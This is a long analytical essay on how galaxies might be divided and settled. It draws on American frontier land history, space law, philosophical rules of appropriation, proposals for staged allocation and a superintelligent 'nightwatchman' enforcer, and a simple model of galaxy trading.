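Assadi describes three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong cooperation between separate powers, and a strong advantage for defence. He argues that if all three were missing, it is hard to see how people could avoid such a future. If he is right, and each condition has a 70 per cent chance of holding even if the others fail, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 per cent. If each has a 50 per cent chance, it is at least 12.5 per cent.

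Rules against racing, whether set by a government or an agreement, would have to be in force by the time economic growth around the Sun slows. Hanson points out that while that economy is still growing quickly, later and better ships can overtake anyone who leaves without permission. Once growth slows, the first to leave may be impossible to catch. A world government that banned launches for a million years and then collapsed would only have postponed the race, because almost all the galaxies would still be within reach.

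A defensive advantage would help altruists only once they held territory. Assadi compares such territory to remote islands where hunter-gatherers kept their way of life because farmers could not yet reach them. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of space will cut groups of galaxies off from one another, and each owner will then be safe from all the others. But this isolation would protect Locusts as well as altruists. It would also intensify the race, since a galaxy that nobody can take back is worth more to whoever gets there first.

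The winners might be content. In Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi says it is a reasonable bet that whoever lives in such a future will think it reasonable. Colonists whose ancestors spent a million years competing to expand would probably love expanding, even though hardly anyone at the start would have chosen that for them.

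## Who took frontier land in the past?

People have often divided up land that their own law treated as unowned. Economists have studied the North American frontier especially closely. Companies, churches, governments, speculators and farming families all claimed land there between the early 1600s and the early 1900s, for very different reasons.

People already lived on almost all frontier land, and settlers and their governments took it from them. *Late Homesteading* (Allen and Leonard 2024) reports that the United States cut Sioux land from 134 million acres to 15 million in 1877. From 1887 to 1934, laws that divided reservations into private plots took 90 to 100 million acres from the tribes, about two-thirds of their land.

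Empires also sold one another claims to places that neither controlled. In 1803 France sold the United States its claim to more than 828,000 square miles for $15 million, according to the Census Bureau's *History and the Census*, which works out to about 3 cents an acre. The people who lived there took no part in the sale, so in effect the United States paid France not to compete for their land.

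This limits what we can learn from the frontier about settling empty space. Settlers had to drive people out or be willing to live where others had done so. Someone who would refuse to do either might happily settle an uninhabited galaxy.

### Companies and churches

King James I chartered the Virginia Company in 1606. Its investors had limited money, though their desire for profit had no natural limit. They hoped for gold and a route to Asia, but the colonists at Jamestown found neither and eventually grew tobacco. From 1618 the company offered 50 acres for each person whose passage someone paid for, so rich planters could gain more land by bringing in more servants. Thousands of people sailed to Virginia, but only about 1,200 colonists were alive there in 1625, the year after the king took over the colony.

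In 1670 Charles II granted the Hudson's Bay Company all the land whose rivers drain into Hudson Bay, about 1.5 million square miles, though he did not control it. The company wanted furs, which Cree and other Indigenous trappers brought to its trading posts, so it stayed near the shore for most of its first century. In 1870 it gave up the territory to Canada for £300,000 and a twentieth of the best farmland. The company wanted ever more money but had little use for most of the land, so it was willing to sell. A profit-seeking owner of galaxies might sell them too, and the buyers would then decide what happened there.

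Religious groups had more definite plans for their land. About 20,000 Puritans moved to New England in the 1630s to build a society that followed their reading of the Bible. Massachusetts banished the minister Roger Williams for his opinions and hanged four Quakers between 1659 and 1661. Its leaders would not tolerate a rival faith in their colony, but they did not try to impose theirs on the whole continent. Williams founded a settlement about fifty miles away, where people could worship as they liked.

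The Mormons came closer to having an open-ended aim, because they hoped to convert everyone. Brigham Young led the first of them into the Salt Lake Valley in 1847, partly because other settlers did not want such dry land. Two years later they asked Congress for a state covering most of the land between the Rocky Mountains and the Sierra Nevada, with an outlet to the Pacific. Congress created a smaller territory instead. The church lent converts money for the journey from Europe and had founded more than 300 settlements by Young's death in 1877. In 1890, after years of federal prosecutions and seizures of the church's property, church leaders told members to stop entering plural marriages.

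### Governments that needed settlers

The Homestead Act of 1862 gave a settler 160 acres for living on the land for five years, farming it and building a house. The government could have kept the land and auctioned it as prices rose. Allen (1991), in *Homesteading and Property Rights*, attributes the decision to give it away to the need to hold territory that others also claimed. The settlers only wanted farms, but because they had to live on their plots, they would establish American control against the Confederacy, foreign powers and Native tribes, and reduce the cost of policing the border.

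A desire for security should end once the danger has passed. By about 1890 the government had no serious military rival in the West, yet most homesteading came later. In the 16 western states that Allen and Leonard studied, 63 per cent of the 1.27 million homesteads dated from after 1895.

Some scholars argue that the government had come to fear losing land in court. In the early 1890s, for example, federal commissioners tried to make the Kiowa accept small private plots and give up the rest of their reservation. The commissioners returned to Washington with an altered agreement and forged signatures. Lone Wolf, a Kiowa chief, sued, and to general surprise he lost in the Supreme Court in 1903. If a tribe had won such a case after thousands of families had settled on the disputed land, the court would probably have ordered a payment and let the settlers stay.

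To test this, Allen and Leonard matched every land title to the agreement or seizure by which the government acquired the land. They classified land as "taken" if, for example, the government acted alone or never ratified a treaty. After 1895, claimants of taken land were 8.4 percentage points more likely to be homesteaders rather than cash buyers, compared with an average of 78 per cent.

The pattern fits their theory, but it could also have arisen without a plan. Doubtful ownership lowered the value of land, and cheap land attracted few cash buyers. A 1912 map of Montana is better evidence of intent, because officials chose which land to open for larger, 320-acre homesteads. About 84 per cent of the land they chose was taken land, though this would be weaker evidence if most of the land still available in Montana was also taken land.

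A government could settle a distant galaxy in the same way, sending people of modest wants just to strengthen its claim, and those people would then use most of the resources there. Treaties now restrict what governments may claim in space, but treaties did not prevent any of this on the frontier.

### Speculators and families

Speculators wanted land in order to resell it, so their demand for it was as open-ended as their desire for money. Some were saving for a cause. Ezra Cornell is an unusually clear example of an altruist who bought early and waited. He bought rights to federal land and used them to claim about half a million acres, mostly pine forest in Wisconsin that the Ojibwe had given up only a few decades before. He held the land for the university he had founded, which eventually made about $5 million from it.

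Other people obtained land by influencing the government. Anderson and Martin (1987) describe how political gifts replaced auctions. By 1923 Congress had granted nearly 592 million acres to individuals, railroad companies and states. *Change in Private Property Institutions* recounts how squatters formed clubs to defend one another's claims. They then needed the government's help to get legal titles, which they received through laws that usually gave each of them 160 acres.

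Of these claimants, farming families were the most easily satisfied, because a family could plough only so much land with its own labour. But many also wanted farms for their children. A couple with a 160-acre farm and four children who each wanted one the same size would need five farms within a generation, so even families with modest wants could settle a continent as the population grew.

### What kind of people moved

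The share of people who moved varied widely. The Puritans who sailed in the 1630s were about one in 250 of England's population. The Center for Freedom and Prosperity, an advocacy group, quotes much higher figures for emigration from Scandinavia during the 19th and early 20th centuries, about 38 per cent in Norway and 26 per cent in Sweden. Moving to a frontier can therefore become quite common when friends have already gone and the journey is cheap.

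In *Those Who Stayed*, Knudsen (2019) used censuses and passenger lists to test whether the Scandinavians who left were more individualistic than those who stayed. People were more likely to emigrate if they had grown up in households that gave children unusual names, lived without extended family and had weak ties to the parents' birthplaces. Knudsen argues that such people lose less when they leave a community. The difference was smaller where leaving was socially easier. A 2021 version of the paper covers 1.5 million emigrants and 10 million people who stayed.

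Knudsen argues that losing so many individualists also made the communities they left more collectivist, partly because the people who stayed passed their outlook on to their children. If space settlement had the same effect, the outlooks of people on Earth and people at the frontier would diverge even if nobody changed their mind.

*Frontier Culture* (Bazzi, Fiszbein and Gebresilasse, 2020) tested the historian Frederick Jackson Turner's 1893 claim that the frontier made Americans individualistic. It defined the frontier as the line where population density fell below two people per square mile, then counted how many years each county spent near that line between 1790 and 1890. Frontier counties had proportionally more men, working-age adults and children with uncommon names. People in counties that spent longer on the frontier are still more opposed to redistribution. The study found both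 that individualistic people were more likely to move to the frontier and that living there made people more individualistic.

Broadstreet's *On the Frontier Thesis* calls the thesis outdated and notes that many historians objected to the study. One problem is that census takers left out most Native people, so a county could count as nearly empty when it was not. Both studies also rely heavily on children's names, which are an indirect sign of character.

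Class, as well as outlook, affected who emigrated. *From Sweden to America* followed more than a million Swedes and found that children from medium-skilled families were the most likely to leave between 1890 and 1910. The poorest may have been unable to afford the journey, while better-off people had more reason to stay.

People can have any of these traits without wanting unlimited resources. An individualist may be happy with one farm far from his relatives. It also takes a particular kind of person to leave home for good, but people can launch a probe without leaving. Those who claimed galaxies with probes might have nothing in common with emigrants except an unusual willingness to pay for something far away.

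### Paying, staying and racing

Who got a piece of frontier land depended partly on the rules for claiming it. A cash buyer paid at least $1.25 an acre and owned the land at once. A homesteader paid only small fees but had to spend five years there. Allen and Leonard point out that land worth less than $1.25 an acre therefore attracted only homesteaders. Both buyers and homesteaders wanted land worth more than that, and it went to whoever registered first at the local land office.

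Suppose some land was worth $3 an acre. An investor with $10,000 could buy 8,000 acres at $1.25 each and make a profit of $14,000 without ever seeing the land. Cash sales let people with open-ended wants take as much as they could afford, while the Homestead Act limited each homesteader to 160 acres, however much he wanted.

*Homesteading by the Numbers* (Arrington, 2007) reports that people filed about 4 million claims under the Act and that more than half succeeded. Homesteaders received 270 million acres, a tenth of the country. These figures do not fit together very well, since 270 million acres is only enough for about 1.7 million full-sized homesteads, or 42 per cent of the claims, though many plots were larger or smaller. Bunk's *Land Acquisition and Dispossession* counts 2.3 million claims and 900,000 titles by 1912, when many recent claimants had not yet finished their five years.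 By either count, many people who arrived first did not end up owning the land.

Historians disagree about how many homesteaders were honest. In the 1880s William Sparks, who ran the federal land office, campaigned so vigorously against fraud that President Cleveland dismissed him. *Homesteading the Plains* (2017), by Richard Edwards, Jacob Friefeld and Rebecca Wingo, lists many scholars who later repeated the charge, including Fred Shannon and Paul Gates (excerpted on the blog Far Outliers, 2023). Some accounts held that half of all claims were fraudulent.

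Edwards and his co-authors examined newly digitized homestead files. Their most conservative estimate of fraud, quoted in Far Outliers' *Did Homesteading Cause Dispossession of Indian Lands?*, is 8.5 per cent. They also reject Shannon's estimate that fewer than one new farm in six began as a homestead. They calculate, in Far Outliers' *Better Statistics on Homesteading* (2023), that western farmland grew by 231 million acres between 1860 and 1900, and that homesteads made up 76 million of those acres, or 33 per cent. The homestead figure includes unfinished claims, some of which must have failed, and it measures acres, whereas Shannon counted farms.

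*Revisiting an Origin Story* (Cleveland Review of Books, 2019) notes that later historians tended to rely on Shannon's numbers, so their agreement with him adds little. Edwards and his co-authors seem to have the better evidence, at least for the prairies. But their sample of files came from Nebraska, and timber companies had much more reason to hire false claimants in forested areas. Speculators could also acquire land legally, because homesteaders could buy their land for cash after six months instead of waiting five years. More than a fifth of homesteaders did so between 1881 and 1904.

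In Oklahoma the government tried several methods within twenty years. The Census Bureau gives these figures for four of the openings:

| Date | Method | Acres | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1889 | race | 1.9 million | about 50,000 people |
| September 1893 | race | 6.3 million | up to 100,000 people |
| July 1901 | lottery | over 2 million | nearly 170,000 entrants |
| December 1906 | sealed bids | 500,000 | people who could pay, if necessary in instalments |

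The first race began at noon on April 22, 1889. The land had room for fewer than 12,000 farms of 160 acres, and by evening Guthrie and Oklahoma City each had at least 10,000 settlers. Many people in the crowds wanted plots in the new towns, so far fewer may have raced for farms than the crowds suggested. In the race of April 1892, much of the land was poor and most of the land went unclaimed.

The law barred anyone who entered early from claiming land, but many "sooners" hid there overnight and took some of the best plots. Alvin Turner (1993), in *Order and Disorder*, reports that some people at the time said sooners made up as many as half of the successful claimants in 1889, though he thinks this was probably an exaggeration.

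Before the 1893 land race, the government tried to stop people from entering early by making everyone register. It gave 45 clerks five days to check identities and take sworn statements, and they issued about 115,000 certificates, spending roughly 70 seconds on each. People forged, stole and sold certificates, and nothing prevented someone from registering and then hiding on the land. Checking that nobody had launched a probe early would be a different technical problem, but the reward for cheating would be far larger.

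Officials kept using races partly because they thought the alternatives favoured the wrong people. In an auction, landless families would be outbid by anyone with money. Georgia had given away land by lottery decades earlier, but officials feared that a lottery would attract casual speculators who would not race. Races attracted speculators too. Many winners sold their claims within weeks, and some had never intended to farm.

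The organizers of the 1901 lottery wanted to prevent the violence and lawsuits that had followed the land races. They drew more than 6,500 names, about one for every 26 entrants. Winning no longer depended on speed, nerve or how much an entrant wanted the land.

### Whether resale undoes the first division

American evidence suggests that the first division of land can have lasting effects even when people can resell it. This is discouraging for the bargain over the Milky Way, which depends on something like the idea that whoever values land most will eventually buy it. *Property Right Acquisition and Path Dependence* (Allen and Leonard, 2021) used satellite data to compare the modern use of homesteaded land with that of land the government had sold for cash. It found that homesteading had a negative effect on modern land use, which differences in land quality or in the settlers could not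 explain. Libecap also stresses how hard it has been to repair faulty first allocations of property in the West.

This large historical example counts against expecting a market to correct any unfair or wasteful division of the galaxies. Trade could still work in space, though, because a galaxy would have fewer problems like the neighbours, roads and boundaries that make farms hard to combine.

A buyer with enough power can also force an owner to sell. Cattlemen offered the Cherokees $3 an acre for the land that was later opened to settlers in the land run of 1893, and the tribe refused because it wanted to keep the land for later. The government then offered $1.25. When the Cherokees protested, federal officials disputed their title, and President Harrison banned grazing there, which ended the tribe's income from leases. The tribe finally sold for between $1.40 and $2.50 an acre, as Alvin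 Turner recounts. If AI systems or a powerful government wanted galaxies that belonged to people with less power, a recognized claim might get those people some payment but no real choice about whether to sell.

### Land to live on

Most settlers wanted somewhere to live and work. This limited how much land each could use, and it let the government test who was serious by requiring residence. Neither the limit nor the test would apply to someone who wanted to fill a billion galaxies with happy people or shrines. Such a person could satisfy a residence rule if a probe could create residents when it arrived.

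Settlers also could not control what their descendants would want. In Massachusetts, so many of the founders' children did not report a conversion experience that the churches relaxed their rules in 1662 to let the grandchildren be baptized. The colony founded Harvard in 1636 largely to train Puritan ministers, but in 1805 the college gave its chief professorship of divinity to a Unitarian, who rejected the doctrine of the Trinity. Massachusetts stopped supporting churches with taxes in 1833, two centuries after the Puritan migration.

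General habits seem to have lasted longer than particular beliefs. The individualism that Bazzi and his co-authors measured has lasted more than a century after the frontier closed, while few people in Boston today want what the Puritans wanted. If galactic settlers changed in the same way, a founder could expect some lasting influence on how they lived but very little control over their aims. A founder whose probes copied their instructions exactly would have much more control.

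Organizations also changed purpose over time. The Hudson's Bay Company, which once claimed more than a third of what is now Canada, became a chain of department stores and closed the last of them in 2025.

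## Who may own space under present law, and what rules are proposed?

Governments may not claim land in space, whereas a settler's title on the American frontier came from a government that had already claimed the land. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty, which took effect in 1967 and now binds more than 110 countries, forbids "national appropriation" of any part of space, whether by claim of sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means. Article I, however, lets every country explore and use space freely, and most of the legal dispute is about how far countries can go in using what they may not own.

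Article II of the Outer Space Treaty mentions only national appropriation, so some writers conclude that a company or a person could own an asteroid. *Star Wars* (2025), a report from the left-wing British think tank Common Wealth, argues that lawyers long took the ban to cover private owners too, since private property depends on a state to guarantee it. The treaty also makes each country responsible for what its companies do in space. The reading that covers private owners seems better, but it would matter less to someone who could defend an asteroid without help from a court. A country can also leave the treaty on a year's notice.

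The Moon Agreement of 1979 goes further by declaring the Moon and its resources "the common heritage of mankind". Article 11 bars any country, company or person from owning resources that are still in place. The agreement's parties must set up an international regime to govern mining once it is about to become feasible. One purpose of that regime is "an equitable sharing by all States Parties in the benefits" (quoted in O'Brien, *Beyond UNISPACE*).

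Few countries accepted these terms. The L5 Society, a group of American space enthusiasts and entrepreneurs, campaigned against the agreement and helped keep the United States out. Common Wealth counted 17 parties in April 2025, after Saudi Arabia left. The United States, Russia and China were not among them. The agreement also covers only the solar system, so it would not apply to other stars even if every country joined.

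### Owning the ore but not the ground

In 2015 the United States passed a law that lets its citizens own, use and sell minerals or water they extract in space, but disclaims American sovereignty over the places these come from. Luxembourg passed a law on commercial space resources in 2017, the United Arab Emirates in 2019 and Japan in 2021. In 2020 NASA signed contracts to buy small amounts of lunar soil from four companies, one of which asked for one dollar. NASA did this mainly to set a precedent, because the later practice of states can affect how lawyers interpret a treaty.

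The Artemis Accords, a set of principles for exploring space that the United States and seven partners signed in October 2020, take the same position. Their signatories affirm that extracting resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". Uzbekistan became the 77th signatory on 19 October 2026 (Shaw, 2026, *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*). The accords are not binding, and China and Russia have declined to join. The United States also requires its partners in NASA's Moon programme to comply with the accords, so some countries may have signed mainly to take part. Even so, 77 signatures are fairly strong evidence of how governments now interpret Article II.

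The Stimson Center, an American think tank, objects that extracting a resource implies a right to own or license it, which Article II of the Outer Space Treaty forbids by ruling out appropriation "by means of use". Supporters reply that nobody will pay for a mine without a right to what comes out of it. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Exploring New Frontiers in Space Policy and Property Rights* (2021) estimated that private investment in space could double in eight years, thanks partly to stronger property rights. The council credited this to orders from the president it worked for.

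A working group of the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space is trying to agree on principles for using space resources. The committee decides by consensus, so a single member can block a text. The 80,000 Hours career guide's overview of the field, *Space governance*, describes the working group as slow moving. It was still in talks in late 2026. On 24 September it held the first of six planned meetings between its regular sessions (Ünüvar, 2026, *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS*).

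Mining in space is usually compared to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch but no part of the ocean. The comparison fits a company that takes a few tonnes of ice from a large crater, but it fails when extraction uses up the place itself. A company that mines a small asteroid until nothing is left keeps everyone else from having it without ever owning it.

Using a place can also exclude other people, even if nothing is consumed. A few ridges near the Moon's south pole are in sunlight for most of the year. If a company covered one with solar panels, it would own only the panels, but there would be no room for anyone else's. The Artemis Accords add "safety zones" around operations, where others should not interfere. Similarly, a UN agency already assigns orbital positions for satellites without giving anyone title to them. *Space Resources, Common Property, and the Collective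 Action Problem* describes how Tonga obtained six valuable positions this way, over the objection of the satellite operator Intelsat.

In the extreme case of a star, whoever surrounded it with collectors would own the collectors and the energy they gathered, without needing to own the star. An expansionist could therefore take a galaxy in practice while obeying the American reading of the treaty. Someone who wanted a galaxy left untouched would have no legal way to keep the collectors out, and someone content to stay at home would have nothing to sell. This is because present law protects use and does not recognize claims to places that nobody has reached, which the bargain over the Milky Way requires.

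### What would make taking a galaxy fair

Philosophers have proposed several rules for turning unowned things into property. Suppose a hundred equally rich people could reach other galaxies. One of them wants as many galaxies as possible, and the other 99 have no use for any. The rules would give these results:

| Rule | Who uses the galaxies | What the other 99 get |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever first works a galaxy owns it | the one | nothing |
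| The same, but nobody may end up worse off than if it had stayed unowned | the one | compensation for any loss, probably little |
| All own everything jointly, and each has a veto | nobody, until all agree | whatever she will pay for their consent |
| Equal shares that nobody may sell | she uses 1%, and the rest lies idle | shares they do not use |
| Auction, with the proceeds shared equally | the one | little, unless there is a minimum price or a rival bidder |
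| Majority vote | whoever the majority chooses | whatever the majority chooses |

John Locke defended a version of the first rule in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He argued that people own their labour, so they come to own an unowned thing by mixing their labour with it, as a farmer does by clearing a field. He added the proviso that they must leave "enough, and as good" for others, so a man who drinks from a river wrongs nobody because the rest of the river is still there.

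With about 20 billion galaxies in reach and 8 billion people, someone could take two and leave at least two for everyone else now alive. The proviso becomes much harder to satisfy once the population grows or anyone has a linear want. Even a settler who took very little would leave a person who wants every galaxy worse off, because no remainder would be "enough" for her.

Locke also held that people may not take more than they can use before it spoils. Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their light, so an altruist could cite this rule against an owner who leaves a galaxy idle. The rule would also work against anyone who values untouched nature, because Locke considered land left to nature to be waste. Colonists used that argument to justify taking land from people who hunted on it.

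Robert Nozick doubted that working on an unowned thing is enough to make it one's own. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he asked whether an astronaut who clears a plot on Mars would own the plot, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe. He added that someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea loses the juice rather than gaining the sea. He still held that people can acquire unowned things, but he weakened Locke's proviso so that owners need only avoid making others worse off than if the thing had stayed free for all to use.

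Nozick's rule suits expansionists very well. A woman with satiable preferences who would never have sent a probe to a distant galaxy loses nothing when an expansionist takes it, so the expansionist owes her nothing. The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that Nozick compares private ownership only with no ownership. If they had owned the galaxy jointly, the expansionist would have had to pay for her consent, and she might have done much better.

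Joint ownership has the opposite fault. If everyone has a veto, the person least interested in a deal has the most bargaining power, and one fanatic can block every use he disapproves of. Without vetoes, common ownership may just mean anyone can use anything, which leads back to first possession.

Equal division gives each living person about two and a half galaxies. Left-libertarian philosophers such as Hillel Steiner argue that people have equal claims to natural resources because nobody made them. If people can't sell their shares, the use of the universe would roughly match the spread of opinion today, so if one person in a million were an altruist, altruists would control a millionth of it. If people can sell, the first division may hardly affect how the universe is finally used, though it would affect who gets paid.

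In an auction, the result depends on how much of their wealth people are willing to spend. Suppose a group with 1 per cent of all wealth bids everything it has, while everyone else bids a thousandth of theirs. At a uniform price, the group gets about 91 per cent of the galaxies. An auction therefore favours linear wants, but only those of people who are already rich enough to bid, so an altruist with no money gets nothing, however much good she would do.

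Majority vote ignores both wealth and strength of preference. Suppose 1 per cent of people want to fill distant galaxies with hedonium and would give almost anything to do it. The other 99 per cent find the idea slightly distasteful, and each would pay a dollar to prevent it. The majority would win and forbid it, but would gain very little by its own standards.

The minority could offer to pay people to change their votes. In a world of 8 billion, it would need about 3.9 billion more votes. At two dollars each, this would cost every member of the minority about $98. Open vote-buying is illegal almost everywhere, but a party can do something similar by supporting policies its opponents want. The deal would fail if the majority's objection were moral and no payment could change it. That would sometimes be good, because a majority that cannot be bought is also the best protection against someone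 who wants to create a place of extreme suffering.

### Putting off the decision

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill recommends delaying widespread settlement so that people do not have to choose among these rules too early. He is partly concerned about power on Earth, since a country or company with a brief technological lead could use it to seize resources inside the solar system and then outgrow everyone else without using force. Even a millionth of the Sun's output is about two thousand times the sunlight that reaches Earth.

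His suggested restrictions range from informal norms to bans on owning or using certain resources. A treaty could require many countries to approve each claim. It could also take effect only after an agreed trigger, such as the start of very rapid AI progress or the space economy reaching 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. The second trigger could come rather late, because if the space economy then doubled every six months, it would overtake an unchanging Earth economy in less than three and a half years.

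The easiest step might be a clause in a new space law or treaty that makes travel beyond the solar system, or ownership of anything there, conditional on international agreement, perhaps with an exception for verified scientific missions. MacAskill thinks such a clause might meet little resistance. He notes that the Outer Space Treaty keeps referring to "the Moon and other celestial bodies", as if the rest of the universe were an afterthought. The drawback is that the governments concerned do not take rapid settlement seriously. 80,000 Hours suggests that this could help, because a country gives up little by being generous about resources it does not expect to use for centuries, but admits that countries may not behave this way in practice.

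*How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* (2019) makes a similar case for acting early. It proposes using at most an eighth of the solar system's resources, and argues that a limit is easier to adopt before anyone has an interest in breaking it. If resource use grew with the economy at 3.5 per cent a year, it would double about every 20 years and go from an eighth of the resources to all of them in about 60. By contrast, *Developing a Global Order for Space Resources* (2021) favours rules that evolve, with a pioneer stage before a coordination stage. The pioneers would gain experience that lawmakers lack, but they would also have the most to lose from new rules.

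MacAskill would also make early agreements explicitly temporary. Thomas Jefferson argued that every law should expire after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. Intelsat, an international satellite project, began under interim agreements. Negotiations on permanent terms began after five years, and those terms took effect four years later. The temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. A temporary rule about galaxies would work only if nobody could take them permanently while it was in force.

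### Releasing resources in stages

A supplement to the AI 2040 scenario suggests a compromise between dividing everything at once and waiting. As *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* describes it, people would distribute 10 per cent of resources now, 10 per cent in a century, 10 per cent in a millennium, and so on. Later rounds would let people correct earlier mistakes and give those who lost the first round a reason to keep the peace.

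If every wait were ten times as long as the last, the eighth tenth would come after 100 million years, when the expansion of space would have put only about 2 per cent of the reachable galaxies out of range. The final tenth would come after ten billion years, when roughly four-fifths would be out of range. So either the later rounds would have to come sooner, or the most distant galaxies would have to be allocated first.

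The essay favors releasing resources by distance. People would allocate everything within 1,000 light years now, roughly ten million stars, and assign each further shell of 1,000 light years through a later contest or civic process. With about 16 million shells, releasing one a year would lose almost nothing, but at one a century about a quarter of the reachable volume would move out of range before it was assigned.

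Staging would help patient savers and any movement still gaining converts, including a fanatical one, because they would do better in later rounds than in the first. A commenter on the essay expected people to exploit the rounds by copying themselves. Someone who doubled the number of her copies every three years would have more than eight billion within a century, enough to outvote everyone alive today. The essay's author replied that the rules could count all of a person's copies as one claimant. That seems workable for exact copies, but harder for copies who have lived apart for ninety years, or for children whose parent has secretly designed them to share her aims.

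Another commenter argued that property is power, so the winners of an early round would use their gains to rig the next. Distance would limit this at first, because no probe could travel more than 100 light years in a century, and the owners of far galaxies would have received nothing from them by then. But they could borrow against their claims or sell them, and use the money at home.

A reader of Forethought's plan for policing space proposed a more cautious approach. Society would multiply everyone's resources by ten, see what went wrong, and repeat, instead of handing each person a share of the universe. Going from humanity's present power use to the Sun's whole output would take between 13 and 14 steps. This way, people would experience great wealth while still close enough together to fix the problems it caused.

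### An enforcer on every probe

All these rules need someone to enforce them. In 1494, about a year after Columbus returned from his first voyage, Spain and Portugal agreed on a line dividing the non-Christian world between them. Other powers largely ignored it. A treaty about galaxies would be even easier to ignore, because news of a violation could take millions of years to arrive.

In August 2026 Forethought proposed that every probe leaving the solar system should carry a superintelligent AI to enforce a short universal code. It calls this AI a "nightwatchman", after Nozick's term for a state that only protects people, property and contracts. The AI would have to be present before any crime, since punishment from another galaxy would come too late.

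The proposal assumes that owners can defend their territory, but argues that they would still need protection from neighbours who might race wastefully for unclaimed resources, create suffering on an enormous scale, or destroy everyone with an experiment or weapon. Such an experiment or weapon might, for example, trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the basic state of space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy all matter in its path. Physicists do not know whether anyone could cause this. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate that the chance is about 25 per cent.

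The nightwatchman would work as follows:

1. It stays more powerful than anyone else in the colony, and monitors heavy industry and new AI systems in order to remain so.
2. It stops any probe from leaving without a copy of itself, and any launch that breaks the rules against racing.
3. It audits how people use computers and other resources, and prevents whatever the code prohibits.
4. It enforces contracts when both sides ask it to, and perhaps collects taxes for shared projects.
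5. It accepts changes to the code from a legitimate authority, such as a universal vote.

The fourth task would make distant trade possible. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth agrees to produce hedonium if Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy, runs copies of Earl. A computer running hedonium looks much like one running Earl from far away, so Andy could cheat for two million years before Earl heard about it. A nightwatchman in Andromeda could check on the first day whether Andy was running the copies.

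The plan would make claims to galaxies secure before anyone arrived, which would give people who stay at home something to sell. It would not decide who owned which galaxy, and it would protect an unjust division as reliably as a fair one.

Reliability is a severe problem. The affectable universe has about 10²² stars, and vacuum decay triggered by a single colony could destroy every other colony it reached. The chance of failure at each star, over its whole history, would therefore have to be far below one in 10²². No amount of testing could establish this directly. Forethought hopes that backups, error correction and mathematically verified software could achieve this level of reliability.

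If every nightwatchman were identical, one hidden bug could affect them all. Using different designs would limit the damage from each bug but make it more likely that some design had one. Suppose each design has a 0.1 per cent chance of a serious flaw. If every colony uses the same design, there is a 0.1 per cent chance that all the nightwatchmen are flawed. With a hundred independent designs, it is almost impossible that all are flawed, but there is about a 10 per cent chance that at least one is. Using many designs is safer for most crimes but much worse for vacuum decay, because one flawed nightwatchman could be enough for it to happen.

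Forethought also accepts that the plan could lock in a bad code. Too many prohibitions might prevent moral progress for billions of years, and too few would leave gaps for ruthless people to exploit. Updates to the code would help only while they could still reach distant colonies, and it is unclear who should vote on them. The nightwatchmen could limit the loss of freedom by switching themselves off once galaxies had drifted too far apart to harm one another, but nobody would then prevent an owner from torturing people in his own galaxy.

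Some people would object to living under permanent surveillance even if it never interfered with them. The writers respond that the surveillance should cover only the gravest crimes and that colonies should otherwise govern themselves. They would not trust any present government with such a system, which could use the same tools to find political dissidents. They would probably oppose their own plan if nobody could build an AI that was strongly guaranteed to enforce only the narrow code.

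## What happens if everyone gets a share and can sell it?

Even an equal, enforceable division of the galaxies would not settle who uses them, because many owners might sell. In a simple example, 1,000 people each own one distant galaxy and one unit of nearby goods, such as houses, land and energy around the Sun. Of these people, 990 care only about nearby goods, and their utility is the logarithm of how much they have. The other ten also want as many galaxies as they can get.

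Suppose each of the ten buyers gives up 0.9 units of nearby goods. Together they trade 9 units for 990 galaxies, or about 0.009 units per galaxy. Every seller now has about 1.009 units, a gain of 0.9 per cent, and every buyer has 0.1 units and 100 galaxies. One per cent of the people now own every galaxy, and all 1,000 agreed to the trade because it made them better off.

But going by Killingsworth's happiness data, each seller gains only about a sixtieth of a point on a 100-point scale. The numbers in the example fit a buyer whose utility is ln(*c*) + *g*/11, where *c* is her nearby goods and *g* is the number of galaxies she owns. She values the trade as much as multiplying her initial nearby goods by about 800.

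### What sets the price

The sellers gain so little because the buyers don't have much to give. The ten buyers own ten units between them, so however badly they want the galaxies, each seller would gain only about 1 per cent even if the buyers handed over everything.

| Situation | Price of a galaxy, in nearby goods | Each seller's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ten buyers agree not to bid against one another | almost nothing | almost nothing |
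| Ten buyers compete, and each spends 0.9 units | 0.009 | 0.9% |
| Ten buyers compete and spend everything | 0.010 | 1% |
| 100 buyers compete, and each spends 0.9 units | 0.1 | 10% |
| Ten buyers start with 1,000 units each and spend 900 | 9.1 | 909% |

In the last row the sellers do very well, but only because the buyers began with 91 per cent of all nearby goods. The buyers give the majority most of those goods in exchange for every galaxy. If nearby wealth is already fairly equal, a small minority can't offer the majority much.

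Competition among buyers matters because the sellers have no use for their galaxies and would each accept any price above zero. A single buyer, or ten who cooperate, could offer almost nothing. The sellers could form a union and refuse low offers, but in the original example even a perfect union could not get them more than 1 per cent.

Sellers also need to know what their claims are worth. *dos capital* lists the conditions under which early investors would end up owning galaxies, and one is that people can still make sensible investment decisions when AI systems far outthink them. Sellers would depend on the same condition, particularly if buyers' AIs negotiate better than theirs.

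When people sell may matter even more. Suppose a tenth of the 990 would come to want galaxies after some years of thought. Those 99 people would regret selling immediately. If everyone waits instead, there are 109 buyers rather than ten. If each buyer spends 0.9 units, the remaining 891 sellers gain 11 per cent rather than 0.9 per cent, so even people who never change their minds do much better by waiting.

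### Owners who want nothing more

With logarithmic utility, the sellers always want a little more, so the buyers can pay them. Suppose instead that one unit of nearby goods satisfies the sellers completely. The buyers then have nothing useful to offer them. A satiated owner might give her galaxy away or never claim it, but she has no reason to sell it. If she has even a faint wish about the galaxy, such as that nobody disturb it, no quantity of nearby goods can outweigh that wish.

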